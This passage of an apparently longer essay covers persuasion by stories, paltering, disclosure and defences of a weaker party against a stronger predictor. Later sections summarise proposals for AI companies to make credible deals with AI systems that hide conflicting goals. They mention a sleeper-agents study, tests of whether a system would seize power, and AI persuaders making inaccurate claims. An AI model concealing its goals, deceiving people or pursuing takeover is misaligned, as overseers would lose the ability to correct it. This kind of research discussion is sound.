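### Stories about shared facts

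The judge interprets each result correctly because she knows how the investigation works. People often know the facts but are unsure what they mean, which gives a persuader another way to influence them. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2021) studies a persuader who can't add or hide facts but can offer a story that explains them.

The listener starts with an explanation of her own. She accepts the persuader's story if it makes the known facts at least as probable as her explanation does, given what she believed before she saw them:

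Pr(facts | his story) ≥ Pr(facts | her explanation).

For example, suppose an investor is considering an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. She assumes, correctly, that his chance of success has always been the same, and before seeing his record she thought every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. Under these assumptions, the chance that his next company succeeds is (successes + 1)/(attempts + 2), which is 4/7, or 57%. The persuader, who wants her to invest, suggests that something changed after the second failure and only the last three companies matter. The same formula then gives 4/5, or 80%.

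She compares how probable each explanation makes this exact record. Under hers, the probability is 1/60, or 1.7%. Under his, two failures in a row have a probability of 1/3 and three successes in a row have a probability of 1/4, so the whole record has a probability of 1/12, or 8.3%. His false explanation makes the record five times as probable as her true one does, so she accepts it.

His story fits so well partly because he chose the turning point after seeing the record. If she allowed for this by giving each of the four possible turning points an equal chance, the idea that something had changed would make the record only about 2.3 times as probable. Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that listeners don't make this kind of correction, and that they judge a story by how well it fits rather than by who tells it. They report that their main results still hold if listeners demand a better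 fit from biased persuaders. They also assume that listeners never think of new stories themselves. This assumption is strong for people in general, but reasonable for someone facing a much more intelligent party.

A persuader who says something changed when he doesn't believe it is lying. But he might get the same result by asking whether companies from so long ago still matter. Even the lie would be hard to expose, because he and his listener already know all the facts and none of them contradicts it.

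### How far a story can move someone

A story can't make the investor believe just anything. Schwartzstein and Sunderam prove that no acceptable story can raise the probability of a possibility above

(its probability before the facts) / Pr(facts | her explanation).

Suppose another investor thinks 20% of managed funds are good. She believes that good funds have high returns in three years out of four, and bad funds in one year out of four. The probability of high returns in a given year is then 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.35. After a fund has a year of high returns, she puts the chance that it is good at 0.15/0.35, or 43%. A broker's best story can raise this to 0.2/0.35, or 57%, which is enough if she needs at least 50% to invest. But if she had thought only 10% of funds were good, the best story could raise her estimate only to 0.1/0.3, or 33%, so no story would persuade her to invest.

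The limit constrains the persuader least when the facts surprise the listener, because her own explanation then fits them badly. More facts don't necessarily protect her, since a longer record of mixed results gives the persuader more points at which to claim that something changed. She is safer if the additional facts have only one plausible interpretation.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that adding a second, competing persuader doesn't reliably lead people to the truth. Each persuader has to offer a story that fits the facts at least as well as the other's, and the best-fitting stories make those facts look inevitable. A listener who thinks the facts were bound to happen learns nothing from them, so she tends to keep her original beliefs.

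A persuader who understands each listener individually has an advantage, because people start with different beliefs and explanations. Schwartzstein and Sunderam give examples in which a persuader can convince two people with private messages but not with one public message. In *Tailored Stories*, Aina studies a persuader who doesn't know what the listener will observe. The persuader can offer several stories in advance, and the listener adopts whichever best fits what she sees. A politician could offer one story in case he wins the count and another in case he loses, and they would both imply that he is the rightful president.

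### True answers that mislead

*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) defines *paltering* as misleading someone with true statements, and tests how well it works in a face-to-face negotiation.

Eighty students each played the owner of a piece of land. An assistant of the researchers played the buyer, the head of a firm that built housing. The students knew the land was worth $36–44 million for housing and over $60 million for commercial development, but didn't know the buyer was planning commercial development. They had instructions to ask him about it. In one group he told them the truth, and in another he falsely said he would build housing. In the third he said, "We have only ever developed residential property before", which was true.

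Each student then wrote down the lowest price they would accept and answered questions about the buyer. Afterwards, they learned what he was really planning and rated him again.

| | Truth | Paltering | Lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest price accepted, in millions | $53.6 | $46.5 | $45.2 |
| Believed he planned commercial use | 92% | 8% | 3% |
| Trust before learning the plan (1 to 7) | 4.7 | 5.1 | 4.8 |
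| Honesty rating after learning it (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 3.0 | 2.3 |

Paltering worked almost as well as lying, and the difference in price could have been due to chance. The buyer's figure was always $60 million, and the final price was the midpoint between that and the student's figure. Compared with telling the truth, paltering saved the buyer about $3.6 million and lying saved him about $4.2 million.

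The students trusted all three buyers about equally until they learned the plan. Trust then fell by 1.9 points for the buyer who had paltered and 2.2 points for the one who had lied, and willingness to negotiate again fell by 2.1 points for both. In a separate online experiment, 155 people imagined a version of the same sale and also rated the two buyers about equally poorly after learning the truth.

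The experiment didn't include a buyer who declined to answer, so it can't show how much of the saving came from misleading the students and how much from keeping the plan secret. Such a buyer might also have paid less than the one who told the truth.

If a palterer loses about as much trust as a liar when discovered, paltering works better than lying in repeated dealings only when the other party is less likely to discover it. The chance of discovery depends on what the false belief is about. A buyer who misleads a seller about his plans for the land reveals them when he builds an office block on it, however carefully he chose his words.

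People seem to prefer paltering, or misleading others with true statements, to lying. Of 184 executives whom Rogers and colleagues surveyed, 52% said they paltered in at least some of their negotiations, and 21% said they lied. In another experiment, 550 people imagined selling a car that had twice failed to start, for a bonus of one dollar. Admitting the problem gave them a 30% chance of the bonus. Of those who could instead lie for an 80% chance, 55% did. Of those who could instead palter, 71% did, although this raised their chance to only 60%.

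Francesca Gino, one of the five authors, denies accusations that she falsified data in other studies. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, a page about the origin of this paper's data, three of her four co-authors say that she helped collect data only for the survey of executives. The fourth says he doesn't know.

### Assuming the worst

The students could have asked themselves why the buyer hadn't just said no. A buyer who planned to build housing would have had every reason to say so. If they had known that he never lied, they could have inferred from his evasive answer that he was planning something else.

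In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each developed this idea into a general argument, now known as *unravelling*. Suppose an item is equally likely to be worth 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 to the buyer, and he pays whatever he expects it to be worth. The seller has a certificate of its value, which she can show or hide but can't forge.

If sellers never showed their certificates, the buyer would pay the average of 5. A seller whose item is worth 6 or more would then gain by showing hers. Once the buyer realises this, he knows that the remaining items average only 2, so a seller whose item is worth 4 shows her certificate as well. That leaves 0 and 2, which average 1, so the seller with a 2 also shows hers. In the end, the buyer assumes that any item without a certificate is worthless, so no seller gains by hiding one.

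A party that everyone knows never lies is in the same position as these sellers, because its plain statements are as good as certificates. If it would gladly give a favourable answer, a sceptical listener can infer from its refusal to answer that the answer is unfavourable. A stronger party can therefore lose its secrets by being honest, even to someone who can't predict its behaviour at all. In the example with one final offer, the seller could keep her cost secret by staying quiet only because a seller with the higher cost had nothing to gain by revealing it.

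### When the listener doesn't know what is missing

The argument fails if the buyer doesn't know whether the seller has a certificate. Suppose half of all sellers don't have one, through no fault of their own. In a typical group of twelve, six have no certificate, and their items are worth 5 on average. Of the other six, those with a 0 or a 2 keep quiet. The buyer then sees eight items without a certificate, worth 6 × 5 + 0 + 2 = 32 in total, and pays 4 for each. A seller who knows her item is worthless now gets 4 by saying nothing, so the unravelling stops.

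The buyer still pays a fair price on average, because he is right about how many sellers have certificates. If he is wrong, he can lose money. Suppose this seller always has a certificate, but the buyer thinks she has one only half the time. She stays silent when her item is worth 0 or 2, and he pays 4 for items worth 1 on average.

The buyer may also not know that some of the evidence exists. Suppose that a test passes 80% of good items and 20% of bad ones. If the seller shows him one pass, he thinks there is an 80% chance the item is good. But she has privately tested each item up to ten times, stopping at the first pass. If the results are independent, she gets a pass for practically every good item and 89% of the bad ones, so the real chance that the item is good is about 53%. At a price of 6, he shouldn't buy it. The result she shows him is genuine, and he can't draw conclusions from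 the failed tests unless he suspects that she ran them.

In the weekly sale, counting the passes would eventually make the buyer suspicious, because the seller would show him one in about 95% of weeks when he expected one in about half. A seller who could predict when he would become suspicious could show him fewer passes.

### Measured differences in persuasive power

A stronger party may also be better at finding persuasive things to say. *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) treats the computation needed to find a persuasive message as a main source of difficulty in persuasion, for people and machines alike. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with people in nearly 19,000 text conversations. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, a conversation with an elite debater raised people's agreement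 with a British policy by 8.3 percentage points, and the AI systems raised it by a further 4.6. Coaching the debaters didn't close the gap, but limiting the AI systems to the debaters' message length and writing speed did, which suggests that the AI systems were more persuasive because they supplied more information. Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect had fallen to 1.9 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

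Hackenburg and colleagues used an automated fact-checker and found that some AI models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate. The experiments therefore don't isolate persuasion by true statements. But accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with changes of opinion, so a persuader that made only accurate claims might lose little of its advantage. Whether listeners felt that their partner had lied had almost no relation to the share of false claims in the conversation, so their impressions were little help in telling accurate persuaders from inaccurate ones.

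## Can the weaker party stay honest and still protect itself?

People are poor judges of whether a skilled persuader is telling them the truth, so the weaker party needs protection that doesn't depend on detecting the stronger party's lies. It can limit what the stronger party learns and what that party can do with the knowledge, and most ways of doing this don't require dishonesty. Lying in return doesn't help as much, because a party that predicts well will often detect the lie.

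### Facing a perfect predictor

Habryka's *Diagonalization* (November 2025) starts from the worst case, in which the stronger party can simulate the weaker one perfectly and with little effort. The stronger party can then treat the weaker one like any other part of its surroundings. It predicts the response to each thing it could say or do and picks the option with the best result for itself. If the weaker party tries to outguess it, the stronger party foresees the guess and exploits any error in it.

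The game of odds and evens shows how little protection this leaves the weaker party. Each player chooses 0 or 1. The stronger player wins 1 from the weaker player if the numbers match and loses 1 if they differ. If the stronger player can predict the weaker player's choices perfectly, she wins every round. They can't both have this ability, because the weaker player would then foresee her choice and pick the other number, making her prediction wrong.

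His only sure protection is to play minimax, which means limiting his worst result. If she can foresee even his coin tosses, minimax doesn't help, because he loses 1 whichever number he picks. But if he has a coin that she can't predict, tossing it every round guarantees him an average of 0, even if she knows he is doing it.

In the weekly sale, the buyer's minimax play is to buy nothing. That protects him from every trick, but he gives up the 2 a week he would gain from an honest seller. Minimax play assumes that the other party wants to do as much harm as possible. This is true in odds and evens, but in a trade the stronger party usually wants the weaker one to keep coming back.

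The weaker party loses nothing extra by being honest in this worst case. A perfect predictor already knows the seller's cost, so she can't hide it by lying or staying silent.

### Making prediction harder

Real predictors have to work for their predictions. Habryka argues that they need information about how the other party thinks, a model they can run to see what it would do, and a search for words or actions that reliably produce the response they want. His earlier post, *Paranoia*, describes three common defences, and each makes one of these tasks harder:

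| What the predictor has to do | Defence | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Keep the predictor away | A government dismisses employees it suspects of spying |
| Run a model | Act unpredictably | President Nixon wanted North Vietnam to believe that he might do anything to end the war |
| Search for words or actions that work | Ignore whatever the predictor can influence | Courts keep some kinds of evidence from juries |

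Ignoring some information protects the weaker party because it leaves the predictor less to search through. A buyer who looks only at the item and the price can't fall for a clever remark. Being unpredictable also works, because the predictor has to run its model many more times before it knows what the weaker party is likely to do.

None of these defences requires a lie, although Nixon's version relied on spreading a story about himself. They can still have serious drawbacks. A general who suspects that the enemy is feeding his spies false reports can ignore all their reports, but then he misses the true ones. When the United States began screening federal employees for loyalty in 1947, there were real spies to find, but the screening also harmed many innocent people. Habryka thinks such reactions are often appropriate but far from ideal.

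### What the commenters objected to

One commenter on *Diagonalization* counts five strategies instead of three. Keeping information from an adversary differs from keeping the adversary away from things one cares about, for example by not opening a joint bank account with it. Threats like Nixon's are also separate, because they work mainly by making an attack worse for the attacker.

The same commenter distinguishes the careful randomising of minimax play from erratic behaviour. Erratic behaviour may confuse an opponent with a rough model of the player, but an opponent with a perfect model will have foreseen it and may have provoked it for its own benefit. Hackers similarly look for the rare situation in which a program misbehaves, and confidence tricksters look for a story that will make a clerk break the rules. The commenter therefore advises a fully predictable party to follow an established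 procedure and avoid unusual actions, because this leaves the predictor fewer results to choose from.

A weaker seller can protect herself by posting a fixed price. Suppose she has a good item that costs her 2 and is worth 10 to the buyer, who can predict her reaction to any remark. If she haggles, he can search for the remark that brings her price closest to 2. If she always asks for 6 and refuses to discuss it, he can only buy and gain 4 or leave and gain nothing. He will normally buy, so she earns 4 and his ability to predict her doesn't help him. But she must really be unwilling to lower the price, because he would foresee any weakening and wait for it.

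Another commenter rejects the picture of a bigger agent containing a smaller one. Two programs can each print the other's complete code, although neither is bigger. Agents can likewise reason about each other without an endless regress, and the commenter doubts that they can be usefully ranked by size. No program can predict what every other program will do, but one can often prove what a particular program will do. Habryka replied that he hadn't meant to propose a strict ranking, though he still finds the picture useful for the extreme case.

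This objection is encouraging for the weaker party. In the game of dividing ten, the human needed to know only that the program would take whatever he left. Similarly, a buyer who can't follow a seller's reasoning may still know that she would gain by selling him a bad item if he could never trace the defect to her.

The commenter adds that reasoning about a stronger party can be safer than watching it, because the stronger party controls what it shows but not what others deduce about it. Observations can still be useful if the weaker party limits their influence. For example, the buyer could let the seller's remarks add items to his inspection list but never remove any.

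### How much bigger does the winner have to be?

In some contests, even a large advantage in memory gives almost no benefit. *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (Ben-Porath, 1991) studies players who have machines play for them. A *finite automaton* is a machine with a limited number of internal states. Each state specifies a move, and the next state depends on the current one and the opponent's last move. Tit for tat needs only two states, one for cooperating and one for defecting. The number of states measures how complicated a strategy the machine can carry out.

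Each player chooses a machine, at random if they like, and the two machines then play the same zero-sum game forever. Suppose the game is odds and evens, and his machine has *n* states while hers has more. Ben-Porath proved that if her number of states grows more slowly than exponentially with *n*, for example as *n*² or *n*¹⁰, her advantage vanishes as *n* grows, so he can keep the average payoff close to 0, as he could against an equal.

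To do this, he tosses a coin *n* times before the game and builds a machine that plays the results in order, whatever she does. There are 2ⁿ possible sequences. From any given starting state, her machine does noticeably better than chance against only a tiny fraction of them, so it would need an enormous number of states to do well against most.

If her machine is exponentially larger than his, she can win. Her machine starts with a guess at which machine he is using and plays the best reply to it. Each loss rules out the current guess, and her machine moves on to another. There are only finitely many machines with *n* states, so it eventually stops losing. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) showed that about 2ⁿ states, multiplied by a factor that grows much more slowly, are enough to win all but finitely many rounds against every machine with *n* states. She also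 needs almost 2ⁿ states to do this. But *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) found that with roughly 1.999ⁿ states she already wins nearly every round.

The gap is less reassuring than it sounds, because each extra bit of memory doubles the number of states. For *n* = 100, *n*² is 10,000 and 2ⁿ has 31 digits, but a machine with 2¹⁰⁰ states has only enough memory to record 100 coin tosses. Anyone with a pencil could write down his sequence the first time and predict every repetition. A new coin toss every round would protect him far better, because no amount of memory would help her predict it.

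We can infer little about bargaining from this result. Ben-Porath finds that when two players' interests partly coincide and the gap between their machines stays below exponential, the possible equilibria approach the full set the folk theorem allows. In the weekly sale, the parties could still trade honestly at a price of 3 or 9, and the size of their machines doesn't determine which. With a larger gap, the guaranteed minimum for the player with the smaller machine can fall in some games, but in the sale it stays at 0 because either party can always refuse to trade.

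Ben-Porath also distinguishes how complicated a strategy is from how hard it is to choose. His players can consider every machine of the permitted size and pick the best, but a more intelligent party may be stronger mainly because it chooses better.

The result also doesn't protect anyone from persuasion. Randomness works in odds and evens because the weaker player has nothing to learn from the stronger one. If a buyer tossed a coin to decide whether to believe the seller, she couldn't predict his choice. But if she called everything good, he would still lose an average of 1 on each purchase at a price of 6.

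### Refusing to answer

A seller can keep her reservation price secret by refusing to discuss it, provided she would also refuse if the price were different. Yudkowsky considers how far this method extends in *Meta-Honesty*, where he uses *Glomarization* to mean consistently answering "I can neither confirm nor deny that," whether or not there is anything to hide. A navy that gives this answer about every submarine doesn't reveal which ones carry nuclear weapons.

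The method fails for most everyday questions. Suppose someone hid a fugitive last night and won't say what he was doing. His refusal reveals nothing only if he would also refuse after every ordinary evening. Since he might one day need to hide many different things, he would have to refuse to answer almost every question. The police also wouldn't know about his policy, so they would find his refusal suspicious.

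Refusing to answer at random times helps a little. Yudkowsky suggests that people could use random numbers to decide when to seem evasive even though they have nothing to hide. Suppose a woman has a secret on 1% of days and refuses to answer on all of those days and on 10% of the others. Over 1,000 days, she refuses on 10 days when she has a secret and on 99 when she doesn't. A refusal therefore raises the probability of a secret from 1% to 10/109, or about 9%. To keep it at 1%, she would have to refuse just as often when she had nothing to hide, which here means refusing every day.

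People with favourable answers will also want to make an exception. In the example of the sellers with certificates, items were worth from 0 to 10. If a buyer knows that a seller never shows certificates, he pays 5 for every item, and on average she earns as much as she would by showing them all. But whenever an item is worth more than 5, she would earn more that day by showing its certificate. If she does, the buyer will think worse of the next item she sells without one. People are therefore better off choosing a policy of silence before they know the answers, and defining the topic clearly enough that others can see whether they keep to it.

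A good predictor can learn from the way someone refuses to answer. Yudkowsky notes that if a hypothetical question makes him stop and think, the listener learns something about him from the pause. If a negotiator says "I never discuss my costs" immediately when they are high but hesitates when they are low, the other party can tell which they are from the timing.

Refusing can also reduce goodwill. Yudkowsky cites experiments with 3,883 people in which speakers often thought it more ethical to leave something out than to tell a well-meant lie, while listeners often thought the opposite.

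### Saying when one's word is good

Yudkowsky would lie to the Gestapo to protect people hiding in his attic, so he can't promise never to lie. He proposes being at least as honest as an unusually honest person and never lying about the circumstances in which one would lie. If he says he stayed at home last night, a listener who knows his policy can conclude that he wasn't at the cinema, because he wouldn't lie about that, but can't rule out that he was hiding a fugitive. Everyone who follows the policy should routinely refuse questions that come too close to such secrets, so that people can't use hypothetical questions to extract them.

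Yudkowsky insists that this doesn't permit people to lie as long as they admit it, and worries that the idea may be too subtle for most people. It also allows some lies, so it isn't honesty in the plain sense. But a party that never lies can use the same method by announcing which questions it will always answer and which it never will. The seller might guarantee that everything she writes on a receipt about an item's quality is true and complete, and decline to discuss her costs.

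In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden proposes a similar arrangement for AI companies and their own systems. He wants companies to be able to make deals with systems whose goals conflict with theirs. For instance, a company might offer a system computing time, or money for causes it favours, if it reveals its real goals. It isn't obvious which side is weaker. A company controls what a system sees and can run it thousands of times to learn how it responds, but future systems may understand people better than people understand them.

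A system would have good reason to doubt such an offer, because companies routinely test their systems in invented situations. Suppose a system loses 1 unit of value by revealing its goals, and 99 out of 100 such offers are tests in which it never gets paid. Accepting would be worthwhile only if the promised payment were worth over 100 units. If the company never made fake offers, any payment worth over 1 unit would be enough.

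Complete honesty would deprive companies of valuable safety tests, so Finnveden proposes more limited promises. A company could promise not to deceive its AI systems about deals, and not to put them in invented situations that closely resemble a deal. It could also choose a string of text and always be honest when that string is present. It could compensate systems that end up worse off for helping it, especially if it had deceived them.

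Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns these proposals into a policy a company could adopt. The string becomes a pair of tags marking the beginning and end of a statement, and the company promises not to intentionally deceive a system with anything between them. Outside the tags, it may still use false statements in tests, but it may not make deceptive offers of cooperation to a system that doesn't know about the policy or is confused about it.

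The draft allows two exceptions. A system's initial training text may contain false statements between the tags, since people will discuss the tags online. The company may also test a system with lies between the tags or with fake offers if the system has to withstand every possible input, after training it to expect this. The draft is weaker on compensation, because the company states only that it intends to pay. It promises to keep the systems it has deployed, and records of the situations in which it deceived them, so that it could pay them later.

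### How the other side could check

The promise isn't credible if the other party can't tell whether the company keeps it. An AI system can't easily tell, because its developer selected everything it has learned. Finnveden suggests relying on a large amount of evidence. If the company announces its policy publicly, people will discuss it, and future systems will learn from those discussions. The company can also provide internal messages and records of past deals. A capable enough system might recognise that all this would be hard to fake.

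If that works, the other party's intelligence helps an honest company, because a system that is better at spotting fakes has more reason to believe genuine evidence.

Finnveden knows of no cryptographic scheme that would let a language model check the company's identity without an outside tool, and the company could have tampered with the tool. Such a scheme, in which the company would prove its identity with a secret key, would seem to be a simpler solution.

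The other safeguards in Forethought's draft are meant to prevent misuse or expose it. Only a few administrators may use the tags, and software removes them from users' messages. The company logs every known use, and a compliance officer reviews the log and publishes a report each quarter. The company also promises not to retaliate against employees who reveal violations. If the compliance officer works for the company, though, the reports are weaker evidence than an outside audit.

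A record of keeping promises would help too. Finnveden praises an experiment in which the researcher Ryan Greenblatt offered Anthropic's model Claude a deal if it revealed that it disagreed with its training, and then kept his main promises. The instructions to Claude still included false statements about its situation, though. Finnveden criticises an earlier experiment, from a study of "sleeper agents", in which the researchers put a model in a similar position and didn't follow through when it confessed.

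### What a limited promise costs

A company that makes these promises can no longer test how a system would react to a fake offer of a deal. Finnveden considers this a small loss, since the company can still test whether the system would take a fake opportunity to seize power. But the company can't test a model with every possible lie and still expect that model to trust its offers. Forethought adds that constantly reminding a system of the policy might distract it from its work and make it more likely to notice when someone is testing it.

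The limits of the promise are also hard to define. Finnveden considered a rule against falsely telling a system that it would benefit from doing something that also helped its developers or humanity, but such exchanges are so common that the rule would forbid many harmless tests. He settled for a list of examples and a vaguer rule against imitating them too closely. Forethought leaves open how the promise should apply when a company changes a system's beliefs by altering its internal workings instead of telling it something. Vague limits make it easier for a clever party to follow a promise's wording while defeating its purpose.

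Guaranteeing some statements may also reduce trust in the rest. If a company made an important offer without the tags, a system might reasonably wonder why. Forethought tries to avoid this by reserving the tags for rare occasions and stating that their absence isn't normally a sign of deception.

Even a completely credible promise can't secure every deal. Finnveden points out that no company could fully compensate a system for giving up an 80% chance of taking over the world.

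### Help from outsiders

Habryka acknowledges that his model has only two parties, so it leaves out auditors and agreements with friendly parties. These can protect the weaker party in ways it couldn't protect itself alone.

Independent evidence can make trade possible again. *Paranoia* gives the example of a used-car market that fails because buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones, and recovers once they have the cars inspected. In the weekly sale, a buyer who never learned any item's quality would refuse to pay 6. If he paid an inspector 1 to examine each item in advance, he would buy only the good ones and gain an average of 0.5 × 4 − 1 = 1 a week.

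He could pay much less by checking only some of his purchases afterwards. At a discount factor of 0.9, the seller does best to be honest if the chance of discovery is at least 0.22 and he would leave for good after discovering a lie. He could toss two coins after each purchase and call the inspector if both landed heads, which happens a quarter of the time, often enough to keep her honest. On average, he then buys every second week, and each week he pays 0.125 in fees and gains about 1.88.

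The buyer should toss coins to decide which items to check, because if the seller could predict his choices, she would lie about the other items. He should also arrange the checks in advance, because once he trusts her he will want to skip them and save the fee, as Alice did when she was sure of Bob.

The inspector must also be independent. Habryka imagines a car dealer who also owns the inspection company and the company that certifies the inspectors. If the inspector passed everything, the buyer would pay 6 every week, plus the fee, for items worth 5 on average, and so lose 2 a week. Habryka knows of no clear solution when clever adversaries can corrupt every check. The buyer could at least expose an inspector who passes everything by sending him a few items whose quality the buyer already knows.

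An auditor can confirm that a party follows its policy without revealing what the policy protects. An auditor with access to a navy's records could confirm that the navy gives the same answer about every submarine, without telling anyone which ones carry weapons. An outside auditor could also check every use of a company's honesty tags, which no single AI system could do.

Other trading partners improve the weaker party's bargaining position. Suppose the seller has a good item and a cost of 2, and a buyer who can read her perfectly makes one final offer. He will offer 2. If there are two such buyers, both value the item at 10, and they bid against each other, each will raise his bid slightly rather than lose the item, so the price rises towards 10. Knowing her exact cost no longer helps them. She loses this protection if the buyers agree to take turns buying at 2, and repeated dealings can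 make such an agreement stable.

Trading partners can also share what they have seen. The knave among the sellers lied only about a defect that the buyer always blamed on himself. If fifty of her customers compared notes and found they had all blamed themselves for the same defect, they would probably suspect her.
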